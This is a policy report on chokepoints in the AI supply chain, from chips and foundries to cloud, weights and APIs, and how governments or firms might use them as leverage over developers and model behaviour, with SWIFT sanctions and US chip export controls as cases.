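# Chokepoints in the AI stack and their use as leverage over model behaviour

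## The layers of the AI stack and who controls them

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to build an AI system and run it for users: chips, the data centres that house them, the trained model, and the service through which people reach it. Even Google, which designs chips, owns data centres and trains models, relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. A chokepoint is a position in a supply network that many depend on, few control and users cannot quickly replace. Its holder has leverage, the ability to change another party's conduct by granting, threatening to withdraw or altering something that party depends on. That conduct may be a developer's or a user's, or it may be model behaviour, meaning what a model outputs, refuses and does in use, as distinct from how capable it is. Five positions in the AI stack can give leverage: chips, cloud computing, model weights, update channels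 and inference APIs.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the stack as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and its actions can affect every organisation downstream. These paths can be longer than a customer would expect. In the paper's data, drawn from over 13,000 public documents, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud.

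### One request, followed backwards

Suppose a lawyer asks an app to summarise a lease. The app's maker has probably never trained a large model. The app sends the text through an API (application programming interface) to a model that stays on the provider's servers, and the summary comes back the same way.

Along with the lease, the model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider or the app's maker places before the user's request. These instructions might be to write plainly or to decline to predict how a court would rule. A provider may also run a safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference.

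Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most leading American developers keep their best weights private. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download.

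Before a model can answer a user, its weights have to be loaded onto machines in a data centre, which often belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers. Inside these machines, AI chips do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside each processor feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The firm that designed the chip usually doesn't own a factory to make it. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project the pattern with light. Other companies make the lithography machines.

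Suppliers also have update channels, the routes by which they change software, firmware (the software built into a device), instructions or a model already in use. So the lawyer may get a different summary next month without having changed anything.

### Chips and the factories behind them

Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report estimates the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Nvidia's biggest customers have begun to design their own chips. The research institute Epoch AI found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and that it owed this lead to its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs,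 shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Those chips amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the compute shipped in the previous quarter.

Fabrication is much harder to design around, because Nvidia and its rivals use the same foundry. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. Its share of all foundry revenue reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. These percentages understate TSMC's hold on AI, since they include older and simpler chips that many foundries can make. Capacity for advanced chips is a better measure, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* puts TSMC's capacity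 for circuits finer than the 7-nanometre generation at more than 11 times what SMIC and Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, have at 7 nanometres.

Demand further strengthens TSMC's position. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributes the quarter's revenue growth partly to continued supply constraints on the advanced processes that AI chips need. By October, according to supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026), TSMC had become increasingly explicit about the bargaining power its lead gives it. Intel and Samsung offer some competition. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But those were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and neither shows that a second foundry could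 take over the production of AI chips in volume.

Two of the markets that supply the foundry are about as narrow as the foundry market itself. Chipmakers need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to make the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Buyers still depend on ASML after the sale because the machines need its servicing and spare parts. Rhodium Group warns that without such support, China's installed tools would degrade and eventually fail. Foreign companies still have roughly three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools of all kinds, though the five largest Chinese toolmakers have recently been growing by 36% a year.

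Three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the figures are rounded). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so market share can shift quickly among the three even when no new supplier breaks in. China's CXMT aims to mass-produce a version of this memory in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. Whether it succeeds could affect how much AI compute Huawei can produce. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the figure could be around 1% by 2028.

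Most of these companies are based in the United States or in countries friendly to it, but Washington controls a large part of the layer only through allies, which it must persuade or compel to cooperate. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials in Rhodium Group's count, including inputs to chipmaking tools. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that control of the full stack is structurally infeasible for almost any country.

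### Cloud providers and where the compute is

Three American companies sell most of the world's cloud computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each. Over the previous year, Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points and Google's had risen by three.

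These figures cover cloud services in general, including much ordinary business computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers best known to the public own little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* pages, OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. Both developers reportedly wanted their own compute, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

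Few customers switch cloud provider. In the United Kingdom, where Amazon and Microsoft take about 70 to 80% of cloud revenue, fewer than 1% of customers do so in a year, according to Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026), in *Technological Chokepoints*. A developer the size of OpenAI is in a better position than an average British firm because it can sign with several providers at once, as OpenAI has, but it still has to find one with enough idle chips.

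Epoch AI estimated on October 27, 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. American companies also build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China, so a government can have legal power over a machine's owner, over the territory where the machine is located, or over both.

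None of these shares measures control over chatbots. Google and Meta spend much of their compute on recommending content and placing adverts, and Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI developers.

### Weights, update channels and APIs

The developer that trained a model normally controls its weights. By Sim and colleagues' count, the United States had produced 40 leading models by 2025, China 15 and Europe three. The count is a poor guide to each model's quality, but it shows how few countries have developers with weights worth withholding. A developer that rents its machines, however, stores its weights, which are its most valuable file, on hardware that someone else owns.

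Developers lose exclusive control of a model's weights when they publish them, and Sim and colleagues observe that nobody can retract access to an open model after its release. According to Rhodium Group, Chinese developers' main offer to the rest of the world is cheap open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Weights are therefore a chokepoint for the very best models, but much less of one for the rest.

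Suppliers seldom sell update channels separately, so the channels are as concentrated as the products they serve. Nvidia issues the firmware for Nvidia chips, a cloud provider maintains the software on its hosts, and OpenAI decides which version of a model it serves under a given name. Some recipients can decline updates much more freely than others. Someone who runs a downloaded model can ignore a new release for years, whereas someone who uses a model through an API gets whatever version the provider is running that day.

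Model developers and cloud companies both control inference APIs. All the large cloud companies that sell to outside customers serve models through their own APIs, including models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight ones. Market shares for APIs alone are hard to find, but revenue gives a rough idea. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, though this includes consumer apps and advertising as well as API access.

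Sim and colleagues rate a country's exposure at this layer as only moderate, because services such as OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock let a customer swap one model for another behind a single API. That is right for routine work, but easy switching gives less protection to a customer who needs one of the two or three best models, or whose alternatives all answer to the same government. The switching service is also another party that can see the customer's traffic and cut it off.

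### Watching, denying and altering

A party in any of these positions can use it in up to three ways. It can watch what passes through to learn who is using AI and for what. It can deny supply, either by refusing it from the start or by cutting off someone it already supplies. It can also alter what it supplies while continuing to supply it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call the first of these the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect.

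Only altering acts on model behaviour directly. To see why, write *w* for the weights, *s* for the system prompt, *x* for the user's request, *M* for the procedure that runs the model and *F* for any filters around it. What the user receives is then

*answer = F(M(w, s, x))*

Altering means changing one of these terms. Retraining the model changes *w*, rewriting the standing instructions changes *s*, and adding a safety classifier changes *F*. The next answer can then differ even if the user has not agreed to the change or noticed it. Watching and denying both leave the terms unchanged, but denying stops a particular person from getting an answer.

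Surveillance and denial of access can still change a model's behaviour, but only through someone else's actions. A government might withhold chips from a developer until its model refuses to help with biological weapons, but the model will refuse only if the developer retrains it or adds a filter. The developer might instead look for other chips, or make a change that satisfies inspectors but has little effect on what the model does. Surveillance also works indirectly, by making users careful about what they ask or leading providers to act on what they see. In each case the outcome depends on what the target wants and what alternatives it has.

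Direct control over a model's behaviour is not always precise. A new system prompt may fail against a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safeguards, and retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The distinction between denying access and altering behaviour also blurs at the API. Closing an account denies access. A classifier that blocks one kind of question for everybody denies those requests, but it also changes what the service refuses, so this report counts it as altering behaviour.

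The companies in the AI stack that are hardest to replace have little direct control over how models behave. A chip performs the same kind of multiplication for a model that refuses to explain nerve agents as for one that explains them, and TSMC, which has the tightest hold on the stack, has no practical way to tell the two apart. A developer that offers a model through an API can read the questions and change the answers, but many of its customers could switch to another provider or download a model of their own.

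| Position | What the holder can watch | What it can deny | What it can alter | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Who buys and, less reliably, where the chips end up | Chips, memory, factory capacity, tools and spare parts | A chip's speed or functions, through firmware; in practice not what a model says | Both: firms make them, states license their export |
| Cloud | Who rents, how much and when; content only where contracts and technology allow | Accounts and computing capacity | The host software; also prompts and filters where the cloud serves the model itself | Firms, which states can order to act |
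| Model weights | Nothing, unless the holder also runs the model | Copies of a closed model; nothing after an open release | Behaviour itself, by further training; anyone can do this to a downloaded copy | Firms; for open-weight models, anyone |
| Update channels | Which version is in use, and whatever the product reports back | Fixes, new versions and support | Firmware, software, instructions or the model in use | Firms, which states can order to act |
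| Inference APIs | Accounts, requests and outputs | Access for a person, a company or a country | System prompts, classifiers and the model that answers | Firms, which states can order to act |

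## How control of a supply becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman explain how states gain power from such positions in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), an article about finance and the internet. They describe an economic network as a set of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In many networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have a huge number of ties, while most others have very few.

A network can concentrate around a hub without anyone planning it, because newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A messaging service, for example, becomes more useful to each bank as other banks join, and the firm that handles most of the traffic gets better at handling it. Leaving the hub then becomes hard. A challenger needs a better service and must also persuade many users to move at about the same time. Governments later discover that they can use these hubs, which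 businesses built to save money, as leverage.

To use a hub as leverage, a government needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and institutions, such as laws and agencies, that can make its operator obey. A state with these can gain the panopticon effect, the chokepoint effect or both. The internet shows why institutions matter. The United States had the panopticon effect because it could oblige the companies that carried much of the world's data to hand over information. It had no comparable legal means of making them cut off whole countries, and its leaders also thought an open internet was good for American business.

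A state that controls a hub has more leverage than one that can only stop its own exports. Stopping exports affects only the state's own trade, and the target can look for another seller, while controlling a hub also lets a state interfere with dealings between two foreign countries.

The AI stack only partly fits Farrell and Newman's theory, which excludes commodities with many suppliers and no shared network. TSMC isn't one of many suppliers, but its position comes from scale and skill more than from its customers' ties to one another. Each customer could leave on its own if another foundry had the capacity.

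### SWIFT, from terrorist finance to Iran and Russia

SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York rival, the future Citibank, was building. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. In a 1997 competition ruling, the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its network to more institutions, which then came to depend on it too. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

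Governments saw the value of SWIFT's records before they saw that they could use the network to cut off its users. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's data. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier like a telephone company, and held out for most of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury searched the data in secret until *The New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006.

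Investigators used the records to trace networks and identify suspects. Some European politicians objected on civil-liberties grounds, but the European Union accepted the arrangement once the United States shared what it found. In 2017 the Commission, a partner in the programme, called it important and efficient, based on its usefulness to investigators rather than the number of attacks it prevented.

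The United States and the EU used the chokepoint effect against Iran in 2012. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other institutions had relied on SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, publicly accused SWIFT of helping to finance the country's nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, which shut Iran's central bank out of the international payment system.

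Reconnection became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear negotiations and formed part of the 2015 deal. The cut-off therefore gave the negotiators something to offer that Iran badly wanted. The cut-off alone doesn't explain the deal, since it reinforced a much wider set of sanctions and the deal took another three years.

The method achieved less after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions over European objections. Farrell and Newman had judged that Washington might have struggled to act alone in 2012, yet this time SWIFT delisted key Iranian institutions while the EU resisted. European governments tried to build a barter system, INSTEX, that would avoid American finance. It processed a single transaction, according to Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, in *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy*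 (2024). Ford explains that a European company could trade with Iran without using dollars and still lose its own access to American banks. Washington could use the chokepoint without European support, but it didn't get the stricter deal it wanted, and in 2019 Iran began to exceed the old deal's limits on uranium enrichment.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT and later added others, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. The EU did not remove Gazprombank, through which European customers paid for Russian gas. A coalition led by the United States also froze the Russian central bank's foreign reserves and restricted purchases of Russian energy. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) attributes the limited effect of the energy sanctions to China and India, two very large buyers that stayed outside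 the coalition. Russia lost money and access to banks because of the measures, but continued the war for years.

Some of those measures didn't depend on changing anyone's mind. Freezing a government's reserves can make its war harder to pay for even if it never considers giving in. Leverage is narrower because it works only if the target decides to act differently.

### What a cut-off costs

The damage depends on how well the target's alternatives can replace the supply. Economists often measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 5, a 1% rise in the price of one input relative to the others leads buyers to use about 5% less of it relative to the others. A higher σ means the alternatives are better substitutes. Clayton and colleagues assume σ stays constant however much the target has already switched.

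Let *s* now stand for the share of the target's spending that goes to inputs the holder controls, and let *P* be the cost of one unit of the whole mix of inputs. With constant elasticity, *P* raised to the power (1 − σ) is a sum with one term for each input, and each input's share of that sum equals its share of spending. A cut-off removes the controlled inputs, which leaves (1 − *s*) of the sum. The cost of a unit of the mix therefore rises by a factor of

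*(1 / (1 − s))^(1/(σ − 1))*

With the same budget the target can now afford less of the mix. If output is proportional to the amount of the mix it uses, then

*share of output lost = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))*

This works only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is above 1. At 1 or below, the inputs are such poor substitutes for each other that the target can't produce anything without the missing one.

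Clayton and colleagues' equation has one more parameter, β, for diminishing returns. As the target uses more inputs, each extra unit adds less output. The parameter changes the exponent to β/(σ − 1), and the simpler formula is the case where β = 1. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) sets β to 0.8, which makes the losses somewhat smaller.

| Share controlled | Output lost at σ = 5 | The same with β = 0.8 | Output lost at σ = 1.78 |
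|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 13% | 59% |
| 90% | 44% | 37% | 95% |
| 99% | 68% | 60% | 99.7% |

The last column, with β = 1, uses the elasticity that Clayton and colleagues choose for financial services. It measures the loss in the financial services a country gets from its suppliers, not in its total output. Clayton and colleagues estimate that finance is an important source of American power, even though most countries spend little on it, because the United States and its allies often control over 80 or 90% of the foreign supply and the substitutes are poor. In the same estimates, China's power comes almost entirely from manufactured goods.

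The table also shows why the last few points of market share matter so much. The damage depends on the share that the holder doesn't control. At σ = 5, each halving of that share cuts the target's remaining output by 16%, so going from 98% control to 99% does the same proportional damage as going from nothing to 50%. Going from 90% to 99% does as much proportional damage as going from nothing to 90%, because both reduce the uncontrolled share to a tenth of what it was.

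If a second supplier reduces the holder's share from 95% to 85%, the target's loss from a cut-off falls from 53% to 38%. Clayton and colleagues argue that a rival with a tenth of the market could let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure without becoming equally dependent on the rival.

Ford describes officials in Washington reasoning similarly, though without a formula. They left cheaper chips unrestricted because China could buy them elsewhere. In 2020 they restricted software for designing advanced chips, in which American firms had a near-monopoly, and they pressed the Netherlands over ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

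In their formula, Clayton and colleagues assume that the target can buy as much as it likes from the remaining suppliers at the old price. That may be reasonable for a small country looking for another payment service, but it fails for AI chips because the remaining suppliers can't make nearly enough. The calculation also concerns the medium run, in which a firm has had time to change suppliers but not to build a new industry. Cutting off scarce chips would therefore hurt the target more than the table suggests, although its installed chips would keep working.

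The loss can also look much larger to a firm than to a country. When an input becomes more expensive, a firm earns less on each sale and also produces less. In the version of the model that measures lost profit, with σ = 5 and β = 0.8, a firm that spends 90% of its budget on the controlled inputs would lose 90% of its profit.

### When a target gives in

The loss a holder can threaten, however large, sets only an upper limit on what it can demand. Under what Clayton and colleagues call a participation constraint, the target agrees only if complying leaves it at least as well off as refusing. In their basic model, the holder always punishes refusal and never punishes compliance. Real governments and companies are less reliable, so the condition must include the probability of punishment in each case.

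Write *C* for the cost of complying, *L* for the loss from a cut-off, and *q* for the chance of one. Defiance costs the target *L × q(defy)* on average. Compliance costs it *C + L × q(comply)*, because it might lose the supply anyway. It therefore complies when

*C < L × (q(defy) − q(comply))*

If a target has an output of 100 and the holder controls 90% of its inputs, *L* is 44. Suppose complying with the demand would cost the target 20, and the target expects a 90% chance of a cut-off if it refuses and a 10% chance if it complies. The right-hand side is then 44 × 0.8, or about 35, which is more than 20, so the target gives in.

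If the holder becomes erratic and cuts off half of those who comply, while still punishing defiance 90% of the time, the right-hand side drops to 44 × 0.4, or about 18, and the target is better off refusing. If the chance of being cut off were 90% whether or not the target complied, the holder would have no leverage, however much damage it could do. Clayton and colleagues make the same distinction between a threat, which leaves the target a way to avoid punishment, and background uncertainty about policy.

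Leniency can weaken leverage as much as arbitrary cut-offs do. If the holder cuts off only 40% of those who defy it and nobody who complies, the result is the same 18. Holders have reasons to be lenient, since they also lose sales when they cut someone off. A government that deals with many targets over many years has a reason to accept that loss, because others are watching whether it follows through.

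The holder of a chokepoint also has to consider whether its customers will keep depending on it. In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, a dominant country takes everything it can from its customers. They expect this and ban its service in advance, which leaves it with no power. If it can commit to taking only a small fixed share, they keep using the service and everyone is better off, including the dominant country. In the general version of the model, customers only tend towards separation and don't cut themselves off completely. Even so, the dominant country has a purely selfish reason to limit what it takes, provided it can convince customers that it will.

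### How often economic pressure works

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition counted sanctions as successful in 40 of 115 cases, or about a third. The book gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9.

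In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, and in eight he found no sign that the target had made the concession. That would put the success rate below 5%. Elliott defended the original approach in a reply the next year. Much of the gap between the original rate of a third and Pape's comes from different standards of proof. Sanctions that helped alongside other pressure can score well in the original count, while Pape wanted cases with no better explanation.

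Both counts miss some of the easiest victories. A target that expects to lose may concede before sanctions begin, as Daniel Drezner argued in 2003, so a list of imposed sanctions overrepresents stubborn targets.

Neither figure is a good forecast for a chokepoint in AI. Most of the historical cases involved ordinary trade, with a much smaller *s*, and the targets were governments asked to give up things they cared about. Private firms are often easier to move. SWIFT had no national security interest to protect, and after 2001 it yielded to each major demand that Farrell and Newman describe. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives another reason why firms are easier to move. Suppose the United States presses the firms of a small European country to drop Huawei's equipment. Each firm that gives in considers only its own costs, but its departure makes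 the equipment less useful to the remaining firms, which then have less reason to hold out. The country's government would take that wider damage into account.

### Objections to the theory

Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs reinforce themselves over the short and medium term, and the growth of SWIFT supports this claim. They were responding to an older view, associated with the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that networks have several hubs, that dependence usually runs both ways, and that lopsided networks even out with time. Farrell and Newman allow that networks may change in the longer run, so part of the dispute is about how long a government has before its hub loses its dominance.

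The older view that dependence can run both ways has held up better. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) defines a country as powerful when halting a fairly minor industry at home would do wide damage in the target country but cause little further disruption at home. Two countries can hold this kind of power over each other through different supply chains. China's retaliation with rare earths in 2025 was an example, and Farrell and Newman revised their account that year.

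Ford is more sympathetic, but he thinks the original criteria are too strict, because hubs and the institutions that exploit them come in degrees, and governments can build up either on purpose. His example is the Entity List, a US register of foreign buyers to whom American firms may sell only with a licence. Officials sometimes added a buyer mainly to find out what it was purchasing, which created a small panopticon effect. The loss formula supports Ford because it has no threshold at which power begins, but the curve is steep enough near 100% that a strict criterion is a decent rule of thumb.

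The sources are harder to reconcile on how long the power lasts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in AI supply, describes concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology as durable and likely to entrench itself. In Clayton and colleagues' models, the same concentration gives other countries a reason to escape it. Both can be right if the holder seldom uses its power, so frequent use is what to watch for.

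### From compliance to model behaviour

Getting a company to change how its model behaves requires a specific demand as well as the ability to hurt the company. In 2012 SWIFT had a list of banks to disconnect. An order to make a model safe doesn't list the changes required, so the developer can't tell which ones would make a cut-off less likely. The two probabilities in the compliance condition, those of a cut-off with and without compliance, therefore move closer together.

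The holder also needs a way to observe compliance. Other banks can soon tell whether SWIFT has disconnected one of their counterparties. It is harder to tell whether a model will help with a nerve agent, because that can depend on the wording of the request, the version in use and the filters around it. If inspectors catch half of the developers that defy a demand, wrongly accuse a tenth of those that comply, and cut off everyone they believe to be defiant, then defying the demand raises a developer's chance of being cut off by 0.4, the same difference as before. In the earlier example, that is too little to secure a change that costs 20, even though the holder is trying to be fair.

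Finally, the target has to be able to comply. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* describes how a state can have a great deal of power over firms whose conduct it doesn't mind and very little over the firms it wants to change. Its remedy is to threaten those firms' government, which can regulate one industry to limit losses in another. For AI, that could mean withholding chips from a country's cloud companies until its government makes a separate developer add safeguards. This would work only for models whose weights the developer hasn't published.

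## Chips: what export licences can and cannot do

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before passing listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. Since 2022 it has tried to prevent China from obtaining the most powerful AI chips. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, destination and user.

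### How the control works

BIS measures a chip's performance mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The strictest control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some chips with a lower TPP but high performance for their area of silicon, because buyers could otherwise get round the limit by using more of them.

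China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. A company with its headquarters in China counts as Chinese even if its data centre is in Malaysia. BIS refuses nearly all licence applications reviewed under a presumption of denial, but considers each application on its merits under case-by-case review.

The exporter also has to find out who will use the chips. Even a chip that could otherwise be exported freely needs a licence if the exporter knows it is for a weapons programme or a buyer on the Entity List. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). These checks rely heavily on what the buyer discloses, and most happen before the chip leaves. Afterwards BIS can't easily tell where a chip is, which is why some people want location checks in the hardware.

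Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a control on goods leaving the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US law to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of listed American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC relies on American tools, so it has to consider US law before it makes an AI chip for a Chinese designer, even though neither company is American. Farrell and Newman found the same kind of power over trade between two foreign countries in financial hubs. The rule for AI chips applies to destinations worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

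### From October 2022 to December 2026

Publishing a threshold lets a chip designer work out exactly what it can still sell. The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The original test for chips also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the resulting models, the A800 and H800. When BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of just under 2,400. The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but its fast memory made it good at inference.

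In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up tiered licensing for advanced chips worldwide, not just for China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the main alternatives to an individual licence: an exception for 18 allies and partners, an allowance for small amounts of compute, and advance approval for vetted data centres. The rule also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Together, these provisions would have given Washington something to grant or withhold in its dealings with most governments.

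Industry and allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there would be no replacement. That November, BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the rule "has never been enforced".

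Policy on individual chips changed even faster. The US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped sales, and relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but by then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. On December 8 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 in return for a 25% fee.

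BIS put this into effect in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 threshold. The rule also requires testing in the United States before export, so chips from Taiwan have to enter the country first, which lets the government charge a 25% import duty on them.

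Few H200s reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler spoke of "minimal exports" in July 2026. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent received the first approved deliveries in August, after Beijing had started granting its own import licences. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

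According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia announced on November 17 that it would stop selling the H200 in China, and set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had brokered the arrangement with Trump, had reportedly resigned the week before in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over chips for Chinese customers.

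As of December 2026, BIS can license H200s for China, but Nvidia doesn't want to sell them. BIS still requires licences for China and other restricted destinations. The November rule extended this requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies.

### How much compute the controls keep from China

Smuggling is the biggest uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling had increased China's compute by half by the end of 2025, but the top of the estimated range is more than five times the bottom.

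In 2026 American prosecutors brought a smuggling case over about $2.5 billion of servers. If servers cost around $40,000 per AI chip, that is some 60,000 chips, or about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate. This figure means little unless the charges hold up, and it leaves out smuggling that nobody has noticed.

Even with smuggling, the controls seem to have held China back. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours strict controls, estimates 2026 production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips on the American side and 62,000 to 160,000 at Huawei. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is a major constraint. They have an interest in saying so, since a shortage excuses weaker products and may win them subsidies, but it would be odd for all of them to invent it.

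Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates how two policy scenarios would affect the balance of compute between the United States and China by 2030. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the machines are. One assumes that Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. The other assumes that Washington enforces limits on remote access, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two versions, because nobody knows how quickly China will expand its own chip production.

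| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is about the same throughout, strict enforcement removes a similar amount of Chinese compute whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. With slow growth, it reduces Chinese compute in 2030 from 20% of the American total to 6%, and with fast growth, from 33% to 20%. The reduction equals 13 or 14% of the American total in both cases, because enforcement cuts off foreign supply but not China's own production. The ratios above make enforcement look far more powerful when growth is slow because they divide American compute by the smaller amount China has left.

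Rhodium Group thinks that a muddled path between the two scenarios may be the most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

### What licences have asked for

With fewer chips, a developer has to train smaller models, train them for less time or serve fewer users. None of this determines what the models refuse to do. If a developer can't get chips regardless of its safety record, it has no reason to improve that record. A shortage might even lead it to use less compute for safety testing.

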